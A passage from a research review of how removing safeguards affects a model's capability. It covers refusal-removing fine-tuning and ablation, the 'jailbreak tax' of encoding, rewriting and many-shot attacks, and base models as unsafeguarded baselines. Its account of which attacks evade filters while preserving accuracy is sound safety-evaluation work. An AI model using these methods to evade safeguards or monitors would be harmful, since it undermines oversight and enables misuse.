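Here x is the layer's input, W is the frozen table of weights, and A and B are two narrow tables that training can change. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, A has 10 rows, and B has 10 columns, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

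In this example, A reduces the input x to 10 numbers, each measuring how far x extends in one direction. If x is at right angles to all 10 directions, BAx is zero and the layer's output doesn't change. BAx can also change the output in only 10 directions. Training therefore has fewer ways to disturb abilities that the examples don't use.

Directional ablation makes a change of the same form, but uses one direction instead of 10 and calculates it beforehand. LoRA training finds the directions that best reproduce the example answers, including their style and length.

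A low-rank change can still be large, because the numbers in LoRA's matrices A and B can become large and few real inputs are exactly at right angles to every direction that A uses. LoRA makes severe forgetting less likely but doesn't prevent a model from learning unwanted behavior.

### Early claims that nothing was lost

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B without apparent harm to its general performance. Its scores rose on two multiple-choice tests, from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense.

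Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, made a similar claim for Llama 3, describing the loss as minimal. The scores changed as follows after fine-tuning with low-rank updates:

| Test | Llama 3 8B, original | Change | Llama 3 70B, original | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 62.6% | −0.7 | 73.6% | −1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82.2% | −1.5 | 84.8% | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 58.0% | −0.6 | 72.3% | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.1% | −2.5 | 59.9% | −0.5 |
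| WinoGrande (common sense) | 68.2% | +4.5 | 77.5% | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.0% | −8.3 | 91.6% | −4.6 |

The average score fell by only 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, but both lost several points on GSM8K, the only one of the six tests that normally requires working through a problem in several steps. A second fine-tuning method lowered their GSM8K scores by 5.5 and 7.7 points.

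Volkov estimated each score from a reduced set of questions, so the figures are imprecise. The smaller model's 4.5-point gain on WinoGrande suggests how far scores can move by chance, because there is no obvious reason why training a model to comply would improve its common sense. No single drop on GSM8K is conclusive, but all four fine-tuned models did worse on it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss was minimal. Volkov also acknowledged that a model could count as compliant while producing gibberish, and left the comparison of answer quality to later work.

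### The Safety Gap study

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI published a study that measured compliance, knowledge and answer quality separately. It covered six Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model separately on three datasets: a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, a small set of examples with harmless answers, and a larger set of examples with harmless answers. The harmless sets simulate what happens when a developer adapts a model for ordinary use and accidentally weakens its refusals.

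They also ablated nine of the eleven models. They could not find a direction in the smallest Qwen model that controlled refusal without disturbing other behaviour, and they failed to produce a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researchers say compliance rose from under 5% in most original models to as much as 95%. That fits the Llama models better than the Qwen models. Four of the six original Llama models answered 3% or less of the requests about biological weapons, and the two with 70 billion parameters answered 18% and 39%. After training on harmful examples, all six answered between 58% and 81%. The original Qwen models already answered between 20% and 75%. After training, four of them rose to between 79% and 98%, but the smallest fell from 74% to 51%. Its score on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, also fell by 6 points,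 so the training may have damaged the model.

Training on the harmless sets also weakened refusals, even though many of the examples in those sets were refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered almost none of the biological weapons requests before training on the larger harmless set, and 86% of them afterward.

Training on harmful examples barely changed the models' knowledge. Except for the smallest Qwen model, no model's score in any of WMDP's three subjects moved by more than 2 points. The larger set of harmless examples did more damage, so using harmless examples evidently doesn't protect a model's abilities. Training on this set lowered the cybersecurity score from 63% to 54% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 61% to 53% for the 32-billion-parameter one. It also involved several times as many updates to the weights, which fits the idea that longer training causes more forgetting.

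The quality of written answers fell much more consistently. Each model answered 100 open-ended trivia questions, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the answers. The last four columns show the change in percentage points:

| Model | Original rating | Ablated | Harmful examples | Small harmless set | Larger harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | +1 | −22 | −15 | −7 |
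| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | −2 | −15 | −16 | −13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | −1 | −23 | −10 | −12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | −1 | −11 | −11 | −8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | +1 | −13 | −10 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97% | – | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 69% | – | −14 | −13 | −12 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 87% | −5 | −18 | −19 | −16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 0 | −5 | −6 | −16 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | −1 | −7 | −12 | −11 |
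| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97% | 0 | −8 | −11 | −13 |

All 33 fine-tuned models received lower ratings than their originals. The losses range from 5 to 23 points in Dombrowski and colleagues' own figures, somewhat below the 10 to 30 points they describe as typical. The ablated models lost an average of 0.9 points, and only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than 2.

In all nine cases, the ablated model answered more of the biological weapons requests than the version trained on harmful examples, yet it wrote better answers to trivia questions. Removing refusals therefore does not inevitably worsen these models' answers, so the poor answers must come from something else that the training changed.

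Larger models generally lost fewer points after training on harmful examples. The three smallest Llama models lost 15 to 23 points, while the largest lost 5. Size made little difference after training on the larger harmless set, where the smallest Llama model lost 7 points and the largest lost 8. The trivia questions may have been too easy to show all the damage to the largest models. A drop from 97% to 92% more than doubles the share of marks missed, from 3% to 8%.

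These losses are small compared with the increase in compliance. The largest Llama model's effective dangerous capability, which is its compliance multiplied by its accuracy on the biology questions, rose from about 0.03 to 0.68 after training on harmful examples. The smallest Llama model reached only 0.33 because it was less accurate and complied less often. The gap in effective dangerous capability between models with and without safeguards therefore grew with model size, while the loss of ability from this kind of training shrank.

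### Why multiple choice hid the loss

Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of WMDP's biology questions correctly both before and after training on harmful examples, but its trivia rating fell from 93% to 70%. Much of the difference arises because the WMDP score depends only on which answer letter is most likely to begin the reply.

Suppose the original model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Fine-tuning might make it far more likely to begin with a word such as "Sure", leaving the letters with 3%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The model would then rarely reply with a letter, but its score would stay the same because A is still the most likely of the four. For the same reason, refusing, rambling, evading the question or stopping too soon cannot lower the score.

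For a trivia question, the model also has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. Fine-tuning can disrupt this ability while leaving the model's knowledge mostly intact.

The trivia test has only 100 questions, so the 23-point fall in Llama 3.1 8B's rating is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the largest model's 5-point fall could be due to chance. Comparisons between individual models are therefore unreliable, although chance can't explain why all 33 ratings fell.

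The AI judge also rated the quality of the answers, so a low rating might mean that an answer was wrong, or only that it was curt or unhelpful. The sample compliant training answers that Dombrowski and colleagues published are short and ask the user for more details instead of completing the task. A model that picked up this habit could get poor ratings without having forgotten anything. If so, better training examples might avoid much of the loss. Trivia questions also need only brief answers, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model writes long explanations or computer programs.

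### Choosing the least damaged version

As with ablation, a misuser can make several attempts and keep the best. Hossain and colleagues therefore made many attempts, mostly by fine-tuning, on each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, they kept the version that gave the most harmful answers among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for responses that were specific and convincing as well as compliant. For every model, at least one of these versions scored above 0.74, including for five models that other researchers had trained to resist such changes.

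The researchers set 10% as the upper limit on capability loss, so it is not an estimate of how much capability models usually lose through fine-tuning. Their result shows that someone who can test several versions and discard the failures can avoid a collapse like Qwen3-8B's.

Some of the selected versions may have lost more than the 10% limit. The researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points for a model that scores 45%, where a 10% relative loss is 4.5 points. Choosing among many attempts favours versions that were lucky with the questions, so a few probably met the limit only for that reason.

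The researchers used MMLU-Pro to stand in for other abilities after finding that losses tend to occur together. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A large fall on MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning of wider damage, but this finding doesn't show that other abilities are safe when the MMLU-Pro score holds up, and the Safety Gap results are a reason to doubt that they are.

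### Defences that weaken the original model

Defences against fine-tuning can themselves make a model less capable. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, several did so before any attack. One defence, called TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. A published version of Llama 3 8B with this defence scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

Part of that loss came from the format of the answers. The TAR model did not give a letter in 22% of its responses, and often wrote out one of the options instead. Its score rose to 24% when an AI judge graded the content of its answers, so most of the loss was real. In return, the defence lowered the harmfulness of the most successful attack by only 0.12.

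Two other defences reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama 3 8B models from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average harmfulness score after malicious fine-tuning was still at least 0.70. Some defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack, but none withstood the full-strength attacks. Ordinary users would therefore get a less capable model, while a determined attacker would lose little more than before. By contrast, the extended refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested against ablation lowered the original models' MMLU scores by only about a point.

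### Bad behaviour on unrelated tasks

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the examples never mention. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Besides endangering others, this could make the model unreliable for an owner who only wanted to remove refusals, because it might give bad advice even on harmless questions.

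A multiple-choice test could miss emergent misalignment, because a model may recognise the right answer and still give a user a bad one. Rating open-ended answers might detect it, but would not distinguish deliberately bad advice from ignorance or a clumsy style. The Safety Gap study did not test for emergent misalignment separately, so its results do not show whether misalignment contributed to the lower ratings.

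### Larger models and models that reason

The 405-billion-parameter Llama model is much larger than any model in the ablation studies, and its small losses suggest that size alone does not make fine-tuning more destructive. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two models above their usual size limit. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. Incoherent answers would not receive such high scores, but the scores don't measure how well the models still do mathematics, programming or other harmless tasks.

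There is less evidence about models that reason at length. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in the Safety Gap study answer without a long chain of thought. Fine-tuning on short, direct answers could teach a reasoning model to skip steps it needs.

OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned gpt-oss models don't show how much ability a model loses when its refusals are removed, because their purpose was to find out how dangerous the models could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than OpenAI's o3 model. This training added skill, which could have offset any ability lost with the refusals. To measure that loss, researchers would need to remove the refusals without teaching the model anything else, then compare its long solutions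 with the original model's.

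## The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model can give worse answers even though its weights are unchanged, because a prompt that gets around a refusal also changes what the model has to read, work out and write. Estimates of this loss, called the jailbreak tax, range from nothing to 92% of a model's accuracy. Much of this variation comes from how much, if at all, each attack distorts the question. Researchers disagree about how much the loss depends on the model. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that larger models lost about as much as smaller ones, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss shrank as models became more capable.

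### How a prompt can spoil an answer

In some attacks, another language model rewrites the request until the target model stops refusing. The rewriting can drop or alter a detail that the answer depends on. If it drops the sentence about a worker's second pay rise from a word problem, no model can solve the problem, however good its arithmetic. Translating the request can also lose or change details, and the target may be less capable in the other language.

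Other attacks encode the request to hide it from refusal training and external filters. The code can preserve all the information, but the model has to decode the request before it can work on it. In transcripts from three Claude models, Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding the questions successfully and answering them well. Claude Opus 4.5 could read several codes that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

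Some attacks also require an encoded reply, to get past a filter on the model's output. A model that reasons in writing may then have to reason in that code. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models translated a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly when they had to write their chain of thought in it.

A long, elaborate prompt also gives the model more to attend to besides the question. Zhu and colleagues counted how many tokens each of their 28 attacks added, and those that added more tended to reduce the model's abilities more (a rank correlation of 0.69). The correlation held separately for coded and uncoded attacks. The reduction was not significantly related to how unusual the added text was, as measured by a language model. The correlation with length doesn't prove that length itself causes the reduction, because longer attacks also tend to combine more tricks and use more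 laborious codes.

Finally, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that complex attacks add noise to replies and often pull them away from the user's original request. The paper sorts replies into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes.

### Two early studies that disagree

Researchers who invented jailbreaks often claimed success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, suspected that many of the jailbroken models' replies were useless. They reran one published example in which GPT-4 had seemed to comply with a dangerous request translated into a little-used language. They found nothing in the full replies that a person could act on.

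They proposed scoring replies for usefulness as well as compliance:

> score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An AI judge sets "refused" to 0 or 1 and rates the other two from 0 to 1. To check the score, five people rated how far the jailbreak had succeeded in 1,361 replies, also on a scale of 0 to 1. Compared with their ratings, a search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48, and the new score by 0.01.

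A low score could mean that the model was unwilling or unable to help. To isolate ability, Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks in two situations where willingness should not matter. They applied the attacks to 313 forbidden requests for Dolphin, an open-weight model already fine-tuned not to refuse, and to 171 harmless MMLU questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at getting safety-trained models to answer tended to lower scores the most.

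The trend for more effective attacks to reduce ability more may be partly an artefact of measurement. Souly and colleagues measured how well each attack defeated refusals by searching responses for refusal phrases, so nonsense counted as compliance. An attack that only confused the model would therefore seem to defeat refusals well while reducing ability. The experiments are better evidence that many attacks reduce ability than that the most effective ones reduce it most.

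*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found much less damage. The researchers studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools such as a search engine or an email program. They wrote 110 malicious tasks, each requiring two to eight simulated tools, and a harmless counterpart to each. They tried a single attack on 15 models and scored how much of each task the agent completed, leaving out tasks it refused.

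Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks under attack and 82.0% on the harmless ones without it. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. Of all 15 models, ten scored lower under attack and five scored higher, with an average difference of only 1.7 percentage points.

This comparison is rough because the harmless tasks may have been easier or harder than the malicious ones. A cleaner comparison is possible for three models, because they refused few of the malicious tasks even without the attack. On the tasks they attempted, the attack lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 62.7% to 61.9%, Mistral Small 2's from 75.8% to 73.0% and Mistral Large 2's from 83.0% to 80.5%. These are relative losses of 1% to 4%.

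The two studies are compatible. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that at least one attack, which they had adapted for agents, does little damage to a model's abilities, while Souly and colleagues showed that many other attacks do more. The agent tasks were also relatively easy, and most of the simulated tools let an agent notice and correct a mistake, so a slightly impaired model could still finish the tasks.

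### Teaching models to refuse mathematics

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers in three ways:

- They told Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology. This instruction went in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which the attacker could not delete.
- They fine-tuned other copies of the Llama models to refuse the same subjects.
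- They reworded grade-school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse.

The instruction made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refuse 99.6% of the mathematics questions, and fine-tuning made it refuse 95.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

Rewording can make a problem harder or accidentally break it. As a control, the researchers reworded the problems again to feature unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those whose fantasy version the model solved. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the fantasy versions, a drop unrelated to jailbreaks.

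The researchers then tried eight attacks. One added an instruction to the system prompt that contradicted the ban, and another fine-tuned the model to answer again. Many-shot prompting preceded the real question with many example dialogues in which an assistant answers forbidden questions. Two attacks searched automatically for text that would make the model comply, one translated the question, and two used another language model to rewrite the request.

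The jailbreak tax varied widely between attacks. A rewriting attack reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K by 91%. The model normally solved 93.9% of these problems, but when it answered under this attack, it was right only about 8% of the time. The largest reported loss in any experiment was 92%. The opposing instruction did not reduce the model's accuracy on mathematics or biology, and many-shot prompting reduced it only a little.

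Even an attack that usually does little damage to a model's abilities can produce a fluent wrong answer. One problem asked how much more one worker would earn than another after a series of pay rises. The model correctly solved a fantasy version about cargo, answering 20 kilograms. After many-shot prompting, it wrote a detailed solution to a smuggling version, but it applied some of the increases to the wrong shipments and answered 7. An unskilled user would have no obvious reason to doubt the solution.

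Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing also lowered their accuracy only slightly. Together with the result from the opposing instruction, this shows that the models still had the knowledge and that the attacks caused the losses. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the researchers had only just taught these models to refuse. They also undid the refusals with correct answers in the same subject, which would tend to preserve or even improve accuracy. Someone who removes a commercial model's safeguards has to undo more extensive safety training, often with worse examples. Dombrowski and colleagues found that models fine-tuned in that way wrote noticeably poorer answers.

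An attack's success rate barely predicted its tax. Under many-shot prompting, the 70-billion-parameter model with the system-prompt ban answered fewer than 20% of the biology questions, but about as accurately as usual. Rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, and the attacks in the study reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. Souly and colleagues had found that more successful attacks tended to do more damage to a model's abilities, but they counted confused, rambling replies as successes, which Nikolić and colleagues' format requirement would have excluded.

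The jailbreak tax did not consistently increase with problem difficulty. On the hardest of five levels in a set of competition problems, the 70-billion-parameter model lost more than 40% of its accuracy under either translation or one of the rewriting attacks, and more than 80% under the other rewriting attack. But the rewriting attacks reduced accuracy most on the grade-school problems, since a question's original difficulty hardly matters if rewriting has removed a number from it.

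The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and found that the tax for most attacks was about as high in the larger models. On biology questions, the attacks that worked best against the largest model also tended to reduce its accuracy the most. Only the opposing instruction and many-shot prompting consistently preserved that model's abilities.

### Twenty-eight attacks on newer models

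Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these losses persist in more capable models. Most of their 28 attacks came from people with experience of breaking deployed safeguards, including specialists at British and American government institutes and participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find weaknesses. Nineteen attacks used codes. The others used methods such as role play, misleading instructions and text optimised by computer to defeat safeguards.

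The researchers applied each attack to harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests: GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, and tests covering virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning (copying and joining pieces of genetic material). For every combination of attack, test and model, they tried ten ways of prompting the model to reason and answer, and kept the best score. A determined attacker would also look for the best prompting method, and no single method was best more than about 20% of the time.

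They tested five Claude models, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time at maximum effort, which lets it reason at greater length. The table gives the average relative loss across the attacks, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP biology | Virology | Lab protocols | DNA cloning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 31% | 33.1% |
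| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 14% | 34% | 18% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 10% | 21% | 11% | 27% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 17% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 6% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 25% | 7.7% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost less than a tenth. On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 was also more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 was normally. Someone who wants the best answers for misuse may therefore do better with a strong model that an attack slightly impairs than with a weaker model that is unimpaired.

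DNA cloning is the exception to the trend. Extra effort raised Opus 4.6's normal score on this test from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the gap between them widened. The test is also small. The reported scores fit a set of only 33 questions, each worth about 3 percentage points. Without DNA cloning, the average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort would be about 3.5%.

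Attacks generally lowered scores more on tests that require reasoning than on tests of recall. To estimate how much reasoning a test needs, Zhu and colleagues compared each model's normal score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP biology, 7 on both the virology and protocol questions, 17 on DNA cloning and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond across all the models.

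For Sonnet 4.5 and both Opus models, ranking the five tests by how much reasoning they needed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy was lost. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never began to reason about it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated prompt uses up some of the capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate. They didn't test this explanation. They call the pattern suggestive because five tests are too few to establish it and the tests also differ in other ways.

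### The attacks that matter most

An average over 28 attacks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a capable attacker would lose, because most of the attacks no longer work. Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology requests to test the attacks against Anthropic's filters for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and most attacks almost never got through. Some complicated codes evaded the filters between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third.

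The strongest automated attack evaded the filters in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the three protected models' accuracy by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the reduction was about 2%. The attack adds text without changing the question, and the researchers think the model ignores the added text. Among 135 versions of that text, those that lowered the filter's suspicion score most did not reduce accuracy more than the rest.

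This result undercuts the hope that stronger filters might force attackers to use prompts so convoluted that any successful attack would produce poor answers. A 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* had already warned against relying on this. Its researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. The model normally answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Both attacks reduced its accuracy substantially, but by very different amounts, which the researchers took as a sign that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

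Agents may still lose a great deal of their ability when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 carried out open-ended biology research, using tools and delegating work to other copies of itself. They used a helpful-only version so that refusals would not affect the results. Nine attacks lowered its score by an average of 40%, from a baseline of 58.6%, with losses from individual attacks ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the question-and-answer tests, Opus 4.6 lost 8% to 15%.

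Some of this loss probably comes from how the researchers adapted the attacks. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in ordinary language, which a monitor could easily read. The researchers therefore told it to keep using the code, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the code. The strongest automated attack also did badly here, because its added text distracted the agent from the task. Zhu and colleagues expect that an attacker could avoid this by optimising the attack for agents.

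Andriushchenko and colleagues' agents lost almost none of their ability, but they worked on short, easy tasks under an attack written in plain language. It is therefore unsurprising that the two experiments' results differ. Neither experiment measured how well an agent performs on a long project under an attack designed for that purpose.

### Do more capable models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, and Zhu and colleagues found a large benefit from more capable ones. Their experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

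| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | Eight, including rewriting by another model | 28, none of which needed another model to write the prompt |
| Prompting | A prescribed answer format | The best of ten approaches |
| Questions counted | Only those the model answered | All of them |
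| Tests | Mathematics and multiple-choice biology | Multiple-choice biology and other science |

The models in the two studies hardly overlap in ability. On biology questions from WMDP, the largest Llama model normally scored 82.8% and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scored 82.2%. Zhu and colleagues' improvement therefore begins at about the level where Nikolić and colleagues' comparison ends. This is only one test, mostly of recall, and the two teams prompted the models differently. Still, the tax could stay high until models reach a certain level of ability and then fall.

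The attacks may matter even more. Encoding a question usually preserves its content, so a better model can recover it, and better decoding was a large part of the improvement that Zhu and colleagues saw. When another model rewrites a question and loses a detail, the target model can't recover that detail however capable it is, so being better at decoding and ignoring distractions would not necessarily help. Rewriting attacks caused the largest losses in the older study, and the newer study did not include them.

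The effort put into prompting also favours the stronger models in Zhu and colleagues' study. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered directly, and the Opus models when the prompt told them to decode the question first. Using a single approach for every model would have lowered accuracy under most attacks by several percentage points. Nikolić and colleagues did not search for the best approach for each model, so their figures may include losses that a persistent attacker could avoid.

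Nikolić and colleagues scored only the questions that models answered, which may understate the tax. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by the total number of questions, so a refusal or an unreadable reply would count as wrong. This makes the small losses they found for Opus 4.6 more convincing. But models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so their tests could not have shown the losses of more than 90% that occurred in mathematics.

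The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than either study suggests alone. Among recent Claude models, more capable models lose less ability under attacks that disguise a question without changing its content. Nobody has shown that this is also true of attacks that change the question. Running the rewriting attacks on the newer Claude models would test this directly. The trend is also unproven for other developers' models, though Zhu and colleagues expect it to hold for them.

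In both studies, the loss of accuracy depends more on the attack than on the model. Many-shot prompting reduced accuracy only slightly at every size of Llama model, and an older kind of optimised text barely reduced it in any of the Claude models. Someone misusing a model needs only one attack that gets past the safeguards and keeps the answers accurate.

### Safety cases and multiple-choice questions

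Before releasing a model, developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe to release. They could argue in it that even if someone jailbreaks the model, its answers will be too poor to help much. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this argument, and recommend that developers assume a jailbroken model gives as much help as an unrestricted one unless they have tested the particular combination of model, attack and task.

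That advice is sensible for estimating the worst case, even though the tax is often real. The losses of 30% or more for weaker models and complicated codes may well frustrate a casual user, but they offer little protection from someone who can find a better attack. A developer cannot predict which attacks people will discover after release.

Zhu and colleagues tested jailbroken models on harmless questions and assumed that the losses would carry over to harmful requests, so their tests don't establish that the models answer harmful requests well. The answer options were also in ordinary language, even when the question was encoded, so a model that had decoded only part of a question could use the options to work out the rest. A request for instructions has no answer options to help the model. The tax on open-ended answers could be higher than these figures suggest, as the losses from fine-tuning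 were.

The usual way of scoring open-ended answers can miss a loss of ability. Souly and colleagues' judge gives high scores to specific and convincing replies, and attacks in which one model rewrites requests for another were among the most effective they tested by that measure. Nikolić and colleagues found that attacks of the same type reduced accuracy the most. Both findings can be true because a specific, convincing reply can still be wrong. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so a model could lose some ability and still do well on them.

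*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter method. Its software splits a reply into ordered steps, then looks up information to check whether each step is accurate and whether the sequence makes sense. Requiring correct answers substantially changed how robust models appeared. In a check of 63 replies, at least two of three human reviewers agreed with the software's output more than 90% of the time at each of the three stages they examined.

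A reply can pass both checks and still leave out something essential, so the paper treats completeness as a separate requirement. The method also scores one reply at a time. A user who gets an incomplete answer can ask again, rephrase the question or combine the useful parts of several replies, and the paper leaves the effect of these strategies to future work.

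## Pretrained base models as an unsafeguarded baseline

A base model has the knowledge from pretraining and has not yet had refusal training, so testing it avoids the damage that an edit, a fine-tuning run or a jailbreak can cause. But it is a poor guide to what a misuser could get from the finished model. It lacks abilities that developers add later, its answers depend heavily on the prompt, and many recent base models refuse harmful requests anyway.

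### Continuing text instead of answering

Because a base model continues text instead of following requests, it may not answer a question at all. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that a base model given an instruction may repeat it, make up more questions, add background information or answer in a form that people don't find useful. Sometimes it writes "I don't know" or gives a simplistic reply. A wrong or missing answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

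The difference between a base model's score and the finished model's doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because developers do much other training between the two versions. Suppose a base model scores 60% on a test, training in instructions and reasoning raises this to 75%, and refusal training then lowers it to 73%. Comparing only the first and last versions would show a 13-point gain and miss the 2-point loss from refusal training.

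### Three models to compare

Three different models could serve as the unsafeguarded version, and each is missing something:

| Model | What it lacks | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | Reliable instruction-following, and the reasoning and tool use that later training adds | What the model learned in pretraining |
| Base model given instruction training without refusals | Any reasoning or tool-use training that its maker left out | The cost of refusal training, if all other training is the same |
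| Safety-trained model with its refusals removed | Whatever it lost in safety training or in the removal | What a misuser could get from the released weights |

The differences matter for tool use, for example. To use a search engine, a model has to write a command in an exact format, stop, read the result and decide what to do next. A raw base model may keep writing and invent the result, since a document that contains a search command usually contains the result too. This would hinder someone who wants help with a long project more than someone with a single factual question.

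Developers can train a model to follow instructions without training it to refuse, and some do for internal tests. Outsiders who start from a published base model usually have far less data and computing power, so their version will probably be worse at reasoning and using tools than the developer's. A model stripped of its safeguards keeps most of what the developer's later training added, so it is the closest of the three to what a misuser would want.

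Some released models are trained to follow instructions but refuse relatively few harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. But its developer has not disclosed the training data, so comparing the model with its base version could not isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

Hossain and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning both base and instruction-trained versions of the same models to comply. Which version became more harmful depended on the model family. With Llama 3, the instruction-trained versions had higher harmfulness scores, apparently because they gave better answers and not because they refused less. With Qwen3, the base versions were more harmful.

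### How much reasoning is missing

Base models already have some reasoning ability, but later training can raise their scores substantially. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model solved 42% of them, while a version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining solved 75%. Using the base model as a baseline would therefore have understated the trained model's score by almost half.

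The researchers then set the first two tokens of the base model's reply and let it write the rest. Accuracy rose to 78%, even though the two tokens contained no instructions or hints about the problem. The same technique raised the base version of Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, matching the version trained with reinforcement learning. In both models, reinforcement learning had made the helpful opening several times more likely but had changed the rest of the reply much less.

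These openings work because of the models' training data. Olmo's training data includes worked solutions written by other AI models, and most of these solutions start with the same word. The researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the later part of the data and retrained the model. Starting the reply with "chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unaltered data. Both figures are low partly because these versions had much less training than the released model. A base model's score can therefore depend on a detail of the prompt that is unrelated to the question.

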